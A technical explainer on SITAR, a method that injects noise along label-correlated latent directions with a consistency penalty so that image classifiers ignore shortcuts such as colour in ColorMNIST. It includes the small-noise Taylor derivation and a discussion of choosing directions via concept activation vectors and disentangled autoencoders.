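# Noise injection and consistency regularisation for making classifiers insensitive to chosen latent directions

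## What the training method does

Noise injection with consistency regularisation trains a classifier so that its output hardly changes when its internal representation moves in a chosen direction. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or X-ray scans, into categories. It first computes a list of numbers that describes the input, which is its internal representation. A direction in the space of such lists can correspond to a property such as a colour, a background or the hospital where a scan was taken. During training, random noise shifts the list along the chosen direction. The classifier is trained to give the correct category despite the noise and to keep its output close to what it would be without the noise.

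This method is mainly used against shortcuts, which are features that predict the label (the correct category) in the training data but not in the conditions of use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many cases. One network classified cows well when they stood on grass but poorly when they stood elsewhere. Another detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate. A core feature, such as the shape of the cow, also predicts the label in the conditions of use.

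Ordinary testing does not reveal a shortcut, because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same coincidence. Accuracy on such images is called in-distribution accuracy, while out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is measured on data where the shortcut's relation to the label has changed. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the layout changed. It could also have solved the task using shape, but nothing in the training images indicated that it should use shape rather than position. Any method for ignoring shortcuts therefore needs some assumption, beyond the ordinary training loss, about what to ignore.

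### ColorMNIST

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Martin Arjovsky and colleagues introduced a small artificial task in which the problem can be measured exactly. They made it by colouring the images of MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits. Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, use a variant of this task to study SITAR (Shortcut Invariance via Targeted Anisotropic Regularization), the closest published example of the training method described above. They posted the paper in November 2025 and a revised version in March 2026, neither of them attached to a journal or conference.

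In this variant, digits 0 to 4 get the provisional label 0 and digits 5 to 9 get the provisional label 1. A random 25% of these labels are then flipped to produce the final labels, which the classifier has to predict. Finally, images with final label 0 are coloured green and those with final label 1 are coloured red, except that 10% of the training images and 90% of the OOD test images get the wrong colour.

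A classifier that uses only colour is right 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test. One that uses only the digit's shape is right 75% of the time in both, because a quarter of the labels are flipped. Using both cues gives no higher training accuracy than colour alone. When they disagree, colour matches the label three times as often as shape does (0.9 × 0.25 against 0.1 × 0.75), so the most accurate rule always follows colour, and shape affects only its confidence.

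Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training data. On this task, it produces a classifier close to the colour rule. In the original experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, the ERM network had an accuracy of 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test with reversed colours. A network given only greyscale copies of the images reached 73.0% in the test, near the ceiling of 75%.

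Success on ColorMNIST thus means scoring about fifteen percentage points lower on data like the training data. Minimising average training loss will not produce such a classifier unless something else in the objective favours it. Arjovsky and colleagues used two training sets, with the wrong colour on 20% of the images in one and 10% in the other, so the colour cue could be identified by its varying strength. Pal and colleagues have only one training set, so they need another way to discourage the classifier from relying on colour.

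### From image to class scores

SITAR uses two parts of its model for prediction, an encoder and a classifier. The encoder turns the image into a latent representation z, which for ColorMNIST is a list of ten numbers. The classifier f is a small network that takes z and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each of the two classes. The output f(z) is this pair of logits, and the class with the higher logit is the prediction.

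The encoder belongs to a β-VAE. Like other autoencoders, a β-VAE compresses an image into a few numbers, and a second network, the decoder, rebuilds the image from them. It adds a weighted penalty that pushes the latent dimensions towards independent Gaussians with unit variance. The penalty is meant to disentangle the representation, so that separate properties of the image end up on separate dimensions. This worked well on ColorMNIST. Pal and colleagues trained a β-VAE on the images without labels and varied one latent dimension at a time. One of the ten dimensions changed the rebuilt digit's colour but not its shape, while others changed the shape but not the colour. The direction to ignore is therefore a single coordinate axis.

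### The objective

Training first makes a noisy copy of the latent representation:

z̄ = z + α (v ⊙ e)

Here e is a list of independent draws from a standard Gaussian, one per latent dimension. The noise scale vector v holds one non-negative number per dimension, and ⊙ multiplies each entry of v by the matching entry of e. Dimensions with larger entries in v get more noise, and those with an entry of zero get none. Noise is called anisotropic if its size differs by direction and isotropic if it doesn't. The noise strength α is a single number that scales the noise in all dimensions.

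The classifier's loss has two terms:

loss = CE(f(z̄), y) + λ ‖f(z) − f(z̄)‖²

The first term is the prediction loss. CE stands for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is low when the model gives the true label y a high probability. It is computed on the noisy copy, so a classifier that relies on a heavily disturbed dimension will often be wrong, which raises the loss. The second term is the consistency term, the squared difference between the logits on the clean and noisy representations, summed over the classes. The consistency weight λ sets how much this term contributes to the total loss.

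In the ColorMNIST experiment, the colour dimension had an entry of about 0.72 in v, and α was 1. Suppose the random draw for that dimension is −1.5, so the colour coordinate moves by −1.08. If the classifier multiplies that coordinate by 3 when computing the logit for "red", the logit drops by 3.24 and adds about 10.5 to the squared difference. For a shape dimension with the same multiplier and draw but an entry of 0.1 in v (a made-up figure), the logit moves by 0.45 and adds 0.2. The penalty for the same reliance is about fifty times larger on the colour axis, so the easiest way to reduce the loss is to shrink the multiplier there.

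Each term covers a weakness of the other. A classifier that returned the same logits for every image would minimise the consistency term but be useless, and the prediction loss rules it out. The prediction loss alone would still let the classifier use colour, because even a blurred colour cue can improve its predictions on average. For small α, the two terms together act as a penalty on the classifier's derivatives along the noisy dimensions, which explains the "Jacobian regularization" in the paper's subtitle.

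SITAR's noise injection and consistency penalty both appeared in earlier work. In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) added Gaussian noise with the same variance to every pixel of an image and penalised the difference between the network's outputs on the clean and noisy images, so that JPEG compression or cropping would not change its answer. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) put an L2 penalty with weight λ on the difference between two sets of logits, as SITAR does, but the second set came from an adversarial example, an image deliberately altered to cause a mistake.

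These methods compute the prediction loss on different inputs. Kannan and colleagues used clean and altered images together. Zheng and colleagues used only the clean image because ordinary training on noisy images made the network underfit. Its score on an image-ranking task fell from 7,312 without noise to 5,065 at the highest noise level they report. SITAR uses only the noisy copy. This probably does less harm because SITAR's noise falls mostly on the dimensions that the classifier should stop using, whereas equal noise on all pixels damages every feature, including useful ones. If so, the choice is safe only as long as v is large mainly on those dimensions.

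### One training step

A SITAR step on one batch of images runs as follows.

1. The encoder computes, for each image, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent dimension. A random draw from that distribution gives z. Every VAE samples in this way during training, and this randomness is separate from the noise e.
2. The decoder rebuilds the image from z. The squared error of the rebuilt image, plus β times the penalty for straying from a standard Gaussian, forms the autoencoder's own loss. For ColorMNIST β was 2.
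3. For each latent dimension, the training code computes the correlation between the means μ and the labels across the batch and takes its absolute value. These numbers are v. The code treats them as constants, so no gradient flows back through them.
4. It draws one noise vector e per image and forms z̄.
5. The classifier processes both z and z̄, which yields the prediction loss and the consistency term.
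6. The code adds the autoencoder's loss to the two classifier terms, and a single gradient update changes the encoder, the decoder and the classifier together.

In the third step, SITAR chooses which dimensions to ignore by assuming that those most correlated with the label are the shortcuts, so nobody has to identify colour as the problem beforehand. The rest of the procedure does not depend on this assumption, and a person who knows which axis to suppress could supply v instead.

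Stopping the gradients in that step prevents training from shrinking the noise without having to change the classifier's behaviour. The noise on a dimension grows with its correlation to the label, so if gradients could pass through v, training could reduce the noise by adjusting the encoder until the measured correlations fell. The code recomputes v for every batch, so the noise still follows the encoder as it develops, but training does not optimise v itself.

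The objective averages over all possible noise draws, and training estimates that average with a single draw per image. The estimate is crude but sufficient, because the gradient is correct in expectation and the errors average out over many steps.

Because the last step is a joint update, the classifier's two terms also send gradients into the encoder. Training can therefore lower these terms by changing the representation as well as the classifier. For example, it could stretch the colour axis so that the noise, which has a fixed size, would blur the colour less. The autoencoder's penalty works against this by holding each dimension near unit variance.

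Implementations should follow the objective given above, which is Equation 4 in the paper. In the first version, the pseudocode's consistency term mistakenly compares the noisy output with the label, while the equation and the paper's theoretical analysis compare it with the clean output. Comparing it with the label adds a second prediction loss and does not directly penalise a change in the output.

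The method uses no randomness at test time. The encoder computes the mean μ for the new image, and the classifier takes μ as input and predicts the class with the highest logit.

### Ignoring the shortcut without deleting it

The method aims to train a classifier that ignores colour even though its input still contains it. If the colour coordinate moves from green to red while the other nine latent numbers stay fixed, the logits should barely change. Pal and colleagues call this functional invariance. It is a property of the classifier f and does not require z to lose the colour. In SITAR, z must keep the colour because the decoder has to rebuild coloured images from it. A second classifier trained on the same z without the noise could still learn to use the colour.

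Many earlier methods instead split the representation z into a core part and a shortcut part and train the classifier on the core part alone. Pal and colleagues object that this often requires explicit shortcut labels or assumes a clean separation that is rare in real data. Their approach does not need a perfect split because v is graded, so a dimension that mixes colour with shape gets an intermediate amount of noise.

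SITAR still needs the encoder to separate colour from the digit to some extent. If the encoder spreads colour thinly over all ten dimensions, no entry of v stands out, and noise strong enough to hide the colour will also hide the digit. In the ColorMNIST experiments, when β was too low to disentangle the dimensions, SITAR's OOD accuracy was about 10%, no better than ERM's.

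## Why small noise acts as a penalty on sensitivity

When the noise is small, SITAR's loss is approximately the ordinary loss on the clean representation plus a penalty on the classifier's derivatives. A derivative measures how fast a logit changes when one latent number changes, so the penalty is on sensitivity, and it weights most heavily the dimensions that receive the most noise. This approximation comes from a second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point from its value, slope and curvature there.

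### One latent dimension

Suppose first that z is a single number and the classifier has a single output f(z). Let δ be random noise with mean zero and variance s². Any smooth function h then satisfies

h(z + δ) ≈ h(z) + h′(z) δ + ½ h″(z) δ²

Averaging over the noise removes the linear term, because positive and negative values of δ cancel. The average of δ² is s², so on average the noise changes h by ½ h″(z) s².

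For the prediction loss, h(z) is ℓ(f(z)), where ℓ is the loss as a function of the classifier's output. Differentiating twice with the chain rule gives

h″ = ℓ″(f) · (f′)² + ℓ′(f) · f″

The noise therefore adds two terms to the average loss. The Jacobian term, ½ s² ℓ″ (f′)², grows with the square of the classifier's slope. The curvature term, ½ s² ℓ′ f″, depends on the classifier's second derivative.

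The consistency term is simpler because the curvature of f contributes only at order s⁴. To first order, the noise changes the output by f′ δ, and the square of this change averages to s² (f′)².

### All dimensions together

SITAR's noise is δ = α (v ⊙ e). Its components are independent, and component i has variance α² vᵢ², so the covariance matrix is Σ = α² diag(v²).

Jᵢ, the Jacobian column for latent dimension i, lists the derivatives of the logits with respect to zᵢ. The vector g holds the first derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits, and the matrix H holds the second derivatives. For cross-entropy, g = p − y and H = diag(p) − p pᵀ, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere.

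1. The noise shifts the logits by d = Σᵢ Jᵢ δᵢ plus a quadratic part, which for logit k is ½ Σᵢⱼ (∂²fₖ/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ) δᵢ δⱼ.
2. The shift changes the prediction loss by g·d + ½ dᵀ H d, up to higher-order terms.
3. In g·d, the linear part of d averages to zero. In the quadratic part, products of noise from two different dimensions also average to zero, which leaves ½ α² Σᵢ vᵢ² Σₖ gₖ ∂²fₖ/∂zᵢ².
4. In ½ dᵀ H d, only the linear part of d matters at this order. The average is ½ α² Σᵢ vᵢ² Jᵢᵀ H Jᵢ.
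5. The consistency term λ‖d‖² averages to λ α² Σᵢ vᵢ² ‖Jᵢ‖².

Adding these up gives

average loss ≈ CE(f(z), y) + α² Σᵢ vᵢ² [ Jᵢᵀ (½H + λI) Jᵢ + ½ Σₖ gₖ ∂²fₖ/∂zᵢ² ]

where I is the identity matrix. With Gaussian noise and a smooth classifier, the third-order terms average to zero as well, so the error is of order α⁴.

Each dimension's term in the penalty is multiplied by vᵢ². The factor of about fifty in the earlier ColorMNIST example comes from this square, since (0.72/0.1)² is about 52.

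In the formula, α and λ affect the consistency penalty only through the product α²λ, so halving the noise strength α and quadrupling the consistency weight λ leaves the penalty unchanged. In the first version of their paper, Pal and colleagues used λ = 10 on ColorMNIST, on the face photographs of CelebA and on the bird photographs of Waterbirds, but set α to 1, 0.1 and 0.01 respectively. The same λ therefore gave penalties of very different strength, with α²λ equal to 10, 0.1 and 0.001.

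The derivation holds for noise with any covariance matrix Σ. The Jacobian part of the penalty is then the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (½H + λI) J Σ Jᵀ. If all the noise lies along one unit direction u, this reduces to a penalty on J u, the rate at which the logits change along u. Ballyk, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech*, derived the prediction-loss part for noise of any covariance on a network's input. They added recorded traces of heartbeats and eye movements to magnetic brain recordings to train a decoder to ignore these signals. Accuracy in recognising imagined digits was 4.7 percentage points higher than with training on the real recordings alone. This result shows that structured noise can help in practice, but it does not test whether the derivative penalty is the reason.

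### The curvature term

With cross-entropy loss, the Jacobian term is never negative because H has no negative eigenvalues. The curvature term can take either sign, since both gₖ and the second derivatives can. If the expanded formula were used as the training objective, a classifier could lower the loss without limit by curving more sharply in whichever direction makes this term negative. Training with actual noise avoids this problem because cross-entropy is never negative.

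*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) explains why the curvature term is usually negligible. Tikhonov regularisation penalises a function's derivatives to favour smooth solutions. Bishop studied noise of variance η² on a network's inputs, under both squared error and cross-entropy. With ample data and a flexible enough network, the error without noise is lowest when the network outputs the average target for each input, which in classification is the true probability of each class. Small noise adds a penalty of order η², which shifts the optimal output away from the average target by an amount of order η². The curvature term multiplies this gap by another η², so it is of order η⁴ and negligible compared with the penalty.

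The argument only requires the average gap to be small. Suppose 90% of the images with a given representation have label 1, and the classifier gives that label a probability of 0.9. The gap is −0.1 for the images with label 1 and +0.9 for the other 10%, so the average is zero even though no individual gap is zero.

SITAR does not quite meet Bishop's conditions, because its penalty is meant to move the classifier a long way. In ColorMNIST's training set, the label follows the shape in only 25% of images where colour and shape disagree. A classifier that ignores colour gives the shape's label a probability of 0.75 on those images, 0.5 above its actual frequency. The curvature term still does little harm at that solution, because the classifier is flat along the colour axis and so its first and second derivatives there are both zero. On the other axes, the small entries of v keep the term small.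 The term could matter earlier in training, while the classifier still bends along the colour axis.

Pal and colleagues mistakenly left out the curvature term in their first version. They argued that because the noise averages to zero, the shift in the logits does too. This is true for a linear classifier but not for a curved one. For example, if f(z) = z², noise of variance s² raises the average output by s². They also rewrote the whole penalty as a single square containing the difference between a root of H and √λ. Expanding that square produces an incorrect cross term, and the correct combined weight is ½H + λI. Neither mistake affects the consistency part, where curvature enters only at order α⁴.

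The revised version restores the curvature term and proves the theorem line by line. It also replaces the classifier's ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, with smooth GELU units. The appendix attributes this change to the curvature term, because a ReLU network is piecewise linear and so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist.

This is a weak reason, because the targeting does not depend on curvature. If every second derivative in the formula is zero, the penalty is still α² Σᵢ vᵢ² Jᵢᵀ (½H + λI) Jᵢ, and v still concentrates it on the colour axis. The revision's remark about locally linear classifiers is hard to reconcile with the appendix on this point.

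Smooth units have a mathematical advantage because the proof bounds the error of the expansion using third derivatives, which a ReLU network lacks at the kinks where its linear pieces meet. A ReLU classifier still has much the same average curvature as a smooth one, but it is concentrated at these kinks. At a kink where the slope changes from 0 to 1, noise with standard deviation s raises the average output by about 0.4 s, which for small s is far more than a term of order s². Only a few inputs lie within about s of a kink, so the average effect over the whole dataset is again of order s².

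### Why the prediction loss alone is weak on confident examples

Both loss terms penalise the squared Jacobian. The consistency term does so with a constant weight λ, and the prediction loss does so with weight ½H, which shrinks as the classifier becomes confident.

With two classes, the eigenvalues of H are 0 and 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the predicted class. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to raising both logits by the same amount, which doesn't change the probabilities. The largest eigenvalue of ½H is p(1 − p), so the penalty from the prediction loss is at most p(1 − p) per unit of ‖Jᵢ‖².

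| Probability of the predicted class | Largest eigenvalue of ½H | Ratio of λ = 10 to that eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 111 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 1,010 |

The row for 0.9 matters most for ColorMNIST, because a well-calibrated classifier that uses only colour gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9. If a shortcut predicts the training labels perfectly, the probability from a classifier that relies on it can approach 1, and the penalty from the prediction loss then shrinks towards zero.

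Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, found the same factor p(1 − p) in logistic regression, a classifier with a single layer of weights. They pointed out that noise then encourages confident predictions as well as small weights, and these two effects can conflict. Suppose the prediction depends only on one feature, with value 1 and weight w. The small-noise penalty is then proportional to w² p(1 − p). It rises until w is about 2.4 and then falls, and at w = 5 it is less than half of what it was at w = 2. Past the peak, a classifier can reduce the penalty by relying on the feature more. The consistency penalty is proportional to w², so it keeps rising as w increases.

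Confident predictions also don't justify dropping the curvature term while keeping the Jacobian term. Ballyk and colleagues say this is justified if either the network is locally linear along the noise or g is close to zero because the prediction is nearly correct. The first condition is sound, but under cross-entropy the second is not enough, because g and H shrink together. If the true class has probability 1 − ε, the entries of both are about ε, so the curvature term need not become small relative to the Jacobian term. Bishop's argument avoids this problem because it relies on gaps that cancel across examples, which can happen while p(1 − p) is still well above zero.

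### Noise inside a network

Bishop's analysis concerns noise on the input, whereas SITAR adds noise to a representation inside the model. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, worked out the penalty for isotropic Gaussian noise added to the input and every hidden layer. Its main part is

R = ½ Σₖ σₖ² Tr(Jₖᵀ H Jₖ)

where σₖ² is the noise variance at layer k, Jₖ is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to that layer, and Tr stands for the trace. They put everything else into a remainder, including the curvature term and the interactions between noise in different layers.

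The prediction-loss part of SITAR's penalty is one term of this sum, with a separate variance for each dimension. Because the noise is added at z, the Jacobian covers only the map from z to the logits, not the encoder. The penalty therefore limits how much the classifier responds to a change in the colour coordinate, but it does not directly limit how far a change in the image moves that coordinate.

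Camuto and colleagues tested whether R dominates the remainder. They built six-layer networks with 256 units per layer for CIFAR10 image classification and house-price regression, with noise variances from 0.1 to 4. They estimated the remainder by averaging the noisy loss over about 1,000 noise draws, then subtracting R and the clean loss. R was larger than the remainder for all 250 random initialisations, and it stayed larger through the first 100 training steps in the ten networks they followed.

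This check covers only the start of training, when a classifier is still unsure and H is large, so it does not show that R dominates once the classifier is confident. In a second experiment, on a dataset of house-number photographs, networks trained on R directly, without noise, had test losses similar to those of networks trained with noise of variance 0.1. This is some evidence that R also describes the effect of moderate noise later in training, but the noise was isotropic and the training had no consistency term.

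*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) starts from the average squared difference between a network's outputs with and without noise in its activations, the same quantity as SITAR's consistency term. Additive Gaussian noise penalises only the weights, while noise that grows with a unit's activity, such as Poisson noise, penalises the weights and activations together. Only the second kind encouraged the network to split into modules. SITAR's noise is additive, so the weight α²vᵢ² on a slope is the same whether an image's colour coordinate is large or small.

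*Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) reports a side effect that a smoothing penalty does not predict. In some recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, the training noise became essential to the computation. These networks performed better with noise than without it, and more training noise strengthened this effect. SITAR runs without noise at test time, so a similar dependence would hurt it, but the consistency term should guard against this.

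### Where the small-noise argument stops holding

The expansion holds only when the noise changes the logits slightly, so a small α is not enough if the classifier's slope is steep. In the earlier ColorMNIST example, the noise causes changes in the "red" logit with a standard deviation of 2.16 (3 × 0.72), which is enough to reverse a confident prediction.

For logistic regression, Wager and colleagues compared the second-order penalty with the exact one under Gaussian noise. The approximation was generally accurate, but it was too high for predictions near 0.5 and too low for very confident ones. It underestimates the penalty for confident predictions because the loss there is almost flat, so the local curvature is tiny, yet an occasional large noise draw can push the example across the decision boundary and produce a large loss.

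*On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (Helmbold and Long, 2014) reports a larger discrepancy for dropout, which often makes large changes because it sets randomly chosen features to zero. The second-order formula implies that the penalty shrinks exponentially with confidence, but the paper's analysis of the exact penalty suggests that it does not shrink. The fading in the table above therefore applies to small noise, and at α = 1 it probably overstates how weak the prediction loss becomes.

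Schluter (2019), in *On approximating dropout noise injection*, went further and called the second-order analysis of dropout ill-founded, because the full Taylor series converges only for limited changes in the logit. Schluter puts the limit at 2π, but for a predicted probability of 0.5 it should be π, since log(1 + eˣ) has its nearest singularities at ±iπ. Noise with a standard deviation of 2.16 exceeds π in about 15% of draws. However, the first few terms of a diverging series can still be a good approximation, and Wager and colleagues' comparison suggests that they often are here. Schluter's result is therefore a reason to check the approximation at the noise level in use, but not to discard it.

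The approximation stays accurate at higher noise levels for the consistency term, because that term compares logits directly instead of passing them through the curved cross-entropy function. If the logits are linear in z, the formula λ α² Σᵢ vᵢ² ‖Jᵢ‖² is exact at any noise level.

The consistency term is still needed when the noise is strong. Suppose, as a simplification, that the colour coordinate is −1 for green images and +1 for red ones. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.72 then changes the coordinate's sign in about 8% of draws. A classifier that uses the noisy coordinate to read colour is right about 83% of the time in training, down from 90% without noise but still above the 75% it could get from shape. The prediction loss alone therefore still favours colour, which fits Pal and colleagues' finding that SITAR with λ = 0 performs like ERM.

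Strong noise can be an advantage when the classifier is not linear, because it can penalise a dependence that the small-noise formula does not detect. That formula uses derivatives, which describe the classifier only in the immediate neighbourhood of the training examples. Suppose that, on this simplified colour axis, one classifier's "red" logit is 3 times the coordinate, while another's is −3 below zero and +3 above. Both give the same logits on clean images and depend fully on colour, but the second has zero slope at −1 and +1, so a penalty on derivatives at those points does not penalise its dependence on colour. With α = 0.1, the noise almost never reaches the step, and the average squared change is practically zero, against 0.05 for the linear classifier. With α = 1, the noise is large enough to cross between the two colours, and the step classifier's average rises to about 3.0, against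 4.7 for the linear one.

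## Choosing the directions the classifier should ignore

Noise injection makes a classifier less sensitive to whichever directions receive the noise, whether they carry a shortcut or a core feature. So the choice of directions determines whether the training helps or harms. Methods for choosing them differ mainly in what the user must know. Some need examples labelled for the unwanted property. SITAR needs only the class labels, but it relies on a strong assumption about how shortcuts relate to those labels.

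### Examples labelled for the unwanted property

Suppose some images come with an extra label t, which is 1 if an unwanted property such as a timestamp is present and 0 if it is absent. The label applies to the whole image, so nobody has to outline the timestamp, and it also works for diffuse properties such as brightness. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in latent space estimated from such examples. The usual method is to train a linear classifier to separate the representations of images with the property from those of images without it, and to use the classifier's weights as the direction.

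Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, recommend a "signal CAV" instead, which comes from the correlation between the representation and the property:

h = Σ (z − m)(t − q)

The sum runs over the labelled examples, m is their average representation, and q is the share of them that have the property. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for a yes-or-no property, h points from the average representation of examples without the property to the average of those with it. To use a CAV for noise injection, the training code would scale h to unit length and multiply it by α and by one Gaussian draw per image.

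The weights of a classifier trained to detect a concept often differ from the direction in which the concept moves the representation, because the classifier also uses its weights to cancel unrelated variation. Suppose a representation has two numbers. Both rise with the image's brightness, and the first also rises by 1 when a timestamp is present. The best way to detect the timestamp is to subtract the second number from the first, which gives the weights (1, −1), but adding a timestamp moves the representation along (1, 0). More generally, if the groups with and without the concept both have covariance C and their means differ by d, the best linear separator has weights proportional to C⁻¹d, while the signal CAV is proportional to d.

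This error matters for noise injection because noise along (1, −1) penalises a classifier only for responding to the difference between the two numbers. A classifier that adds them doesn't respond to that noise, but a timestamp still raises its output by 1.

Dreyer and colleagues measured the error in real networks. They planted artifacts in one class of training images so the networks would learn them as shortcuts. The artifacts were a timestamp on ImageNet photographs, extra brightness in X-rays of hands, and a message hidden in the least significant bits of skin-lesion images. They then ran each image through the network with and without the artifact and subtracted one representation from the other to measure directly how the artifact moves the representation. Their overall alignment score is the cosine between the CAV and this difference averaged over all images.

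In VGG-16, overall alignment, measured by cosine similarity, was above 90% (an angle of less than 26°) for signal CAVs and below 60% (more than 53°) for CAVs from support vector machines and from ridge, lasso and logistic regression. Alignment with the change in individual images was lower, partly because some artifacts barely alter some images, as when a black timestamp is placed on a dark background. Signal CAVs still often scored twice as high as the others.

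In the three datasets with planted artifacts, heatmaps of the pixels that drive each CAV looked much the same for every type of CAV, so they did not reveal the problem. A sensible-looking heatmap is therefore weak evidence that a direction is right.

Pahde and colleagues repeated the comparison at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, with a partly different set of artifacts and a synthetic bird dataset. The support vector machine's weights separated the two groups better at most layers, but the signal CAV (which they call a pattern CAV) aligned better with the true direction at every layer. Putting all latent dimensions on the same scale beforehand improved the alignment of the support vector machine's weights, but the signal CAV still aligned better. How well a direction separates the examples is therefore a poor guide to whether to suppress it.

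Signal CAVs also have a weakness, because the difference between two averages includes everything that differs between the groups. In ColorMNIST's training set, colour and shape agree in 70% of the images (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25). Suppose each is a single coordinate with values −1 and +1. The average red image then differs from the average green one by 2 in colour and by 0.8 in shape, so the CAV for colour tilts about 22° towards shape. The cosine between the CAV and the true colour direction is still 0.93, which would count as good alignment. But if a classifier uses shape and its output doesn't change along the CAV, it must also use colour, with the opposite sign and 0.4 times the weight it gives shape.

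Comparing red and green images with the same label removes the tilt, because colour and shape are independent once the label is fixed. This requires some images in which the shortcut contradicts the label. If there are none, the user can add the shortcut to copies of the images, as Dreyer and colleagues did for their test, and use the average change in the representation as the direction, without needing a CAV.

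A CAV is also specific to the encoder that produced the representations. Dreyer and colleagues froze all layers up to the one where they had estimated the CAV, so that it stayed valid while they corrected the rest of the network. SITAR keeps training its encoder, so anyone using a CAV with it would need to re-estimate the CAV regularly.

### Class labels alone

SITAR scores each latent dimension j by the correlation between its mean μⱼ and the class label y, as in the training step described earlier:

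vⱼ = |corr(μⱼ, y)|

This score is closely related to a signal CAV that uses the class label as the property. Unlike that CAV, SITAR divides by each dimension's spread, drops the sign, and adds independent noise to each axis instead of moving all axes together.

The independent noise allows the method to treat two label-related properties differently. A signal CAV for the class label points from one class average to the other, so it mixes colour and shape. SITAR scores the two separately, provided they lie on separate axes.

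Pal and colleagues base the rule on their core hypothesis that, in a sufficiently disentangled representation, simple shortcuts correlate more strongly with the label than complex core features do. On ColorMNIST, the colour dimension had the highest score, about 0.72. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair, one dimension scored far higher than the rest. Varying it mainly changed the apparent gender of the reconstructed face and left the hair colour largely unchanged.

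The ColorMNIST result provides little evidence about the hypothesis because the dataset guarantees that result. Colour agrees with the training labels 90% of the time and shape 75%. With balanced classes, a perfect colour coordinate therefore has a correlation of 0.8 with the labels, compared with 0.5 for a perfect shape coordinate. Any encoder that puts colour on one axis will give that axis the highest score.

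The same paper's tests with weaker shortcuts are more informative. In one, colour matched the label in only 70% of the training images, which made it a worse predictor than shape. A perfect colour coordinate would have a correlation of 0.4 with the label. SITAR still reached an OOD accuracy of 70.2%, against 66.7% for ERM. One possible reason is that the hypothesis concerns single dimensions. A digit's shape takes several dimensions to describe, so each may correlate only weakly with the label even if they predict it well together. If this is right, the rule tends to select properties that fit on one axis, and it could make the classifier ignore a core feature that does so.

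#### When the shortcut and the label coincide

The assumption matters most when the shortcut predicts the training labels perfectly. For their main CelebA experiment, Pal and colleagues trained only on 66,874 men without blond hair and 22,880 blond women, so hair colour and gender predicted the label equally well.

Suppose someone wanted to recognise gender instead, and worried that the classifier would rely on hair colour. The training images and their 0 and 1 labels would be the same, so SITAR would compute the same scores and still put the most noise on the gender axis. Because gender is now the core feature, the method should fail on this task, even though it succeeds on the original one.

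Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) make the same point about Waterbirds in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*. If every waterbird in the training set appears on water and every landbird on land, the same images and numeric labels define both a bird task and a background task. In *Let Samples Speak*, Li, Liu and colleagues similarly object that methods that treat the simpler feature as the shortcut fail on ColorMNIST if the task changes from classifying digits to naming colours.

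No rule that uses only these images and numbers can get both tasks right. SITAR's rule favours one kind of feature, and the user has to judge whether that suits the task. The decoder makes this fairly easy to check, because the user can vary the highest-scoring dimension, look at the rebuilt images, and decide whether the classifier should ignore the property that changes. The user needs to know what the labels mean but doesn't need labelled examples of the shortcut.

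### The need for a disentangled representation

Pal and colleagues found SITAR's failure at low β by varying β on ColorMNIST while keeping α at 1. At low β, the label correlation was spread over many dimensions instead of peaking on one. Once β reached about 1, colour had its own axis and OOD accuracy rose from about 10% towards the ceiling of 75%.

A simple case shows why spreading is harmful. Suppose the latent dimensions are uncorrelated and have unit variance. Rotating the space leaves the sum of the squared scores unchanged, so entanglement redistributes the noise without reducing the total. If colour lies on one axis with a score of 0.72, the noise variance along the colour direction is about 0.52 at α = 1. If a rotation spreads colour evenly over ten axes, each gets a score of about 0.23, and the variance along the colour direction falls to about 0.05. Every other direction, including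 those for shape, receives the same amount, so the noise is isotropic and remains so when α is raised.

However, the sweep does not isolate this effect, because a low β also makes it easier for the encoder to reduce the noise's effect by stretching the colour axis. The spread-out scores support the disentanglement explanation, but a cleaner test would rotate the latent space of a well-disentangled model without changing its scale.

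#### What an autoencoder can find without labels

It is hard to know in advance whether a β-VAE will give the shortcut its own axis. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee this. For example, two independent standard Gaussian coordinates could encode colour and shape separately. Rotating them by 45° gives two new coordinates that each mix colour and shape but are still independent standard Gaussians. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same images with the same probabilities, so no number of unlabelled images can distinguish the separated version from the mixed one.

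The theorem extends this to every distribution with independent coordinates and a density. For each such distribution, infinitely many transformations preserve the distribution while making every new coordinate depend on every old one.

Disentanglement can still work in practice. Both that paper and *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) point out that real data may have structure that a model can exploit if its built-in biases happen to match the data. Rolinek and colleagues showed in 2019 that VAEs have such biases, because their diagonal covariance favours axes that behave locally like principal components, which are orthogonal directions ordered by how much variation they capture. Colour changes many pixels at once in ColorMNIST, which may be why it received its own axis so readily.

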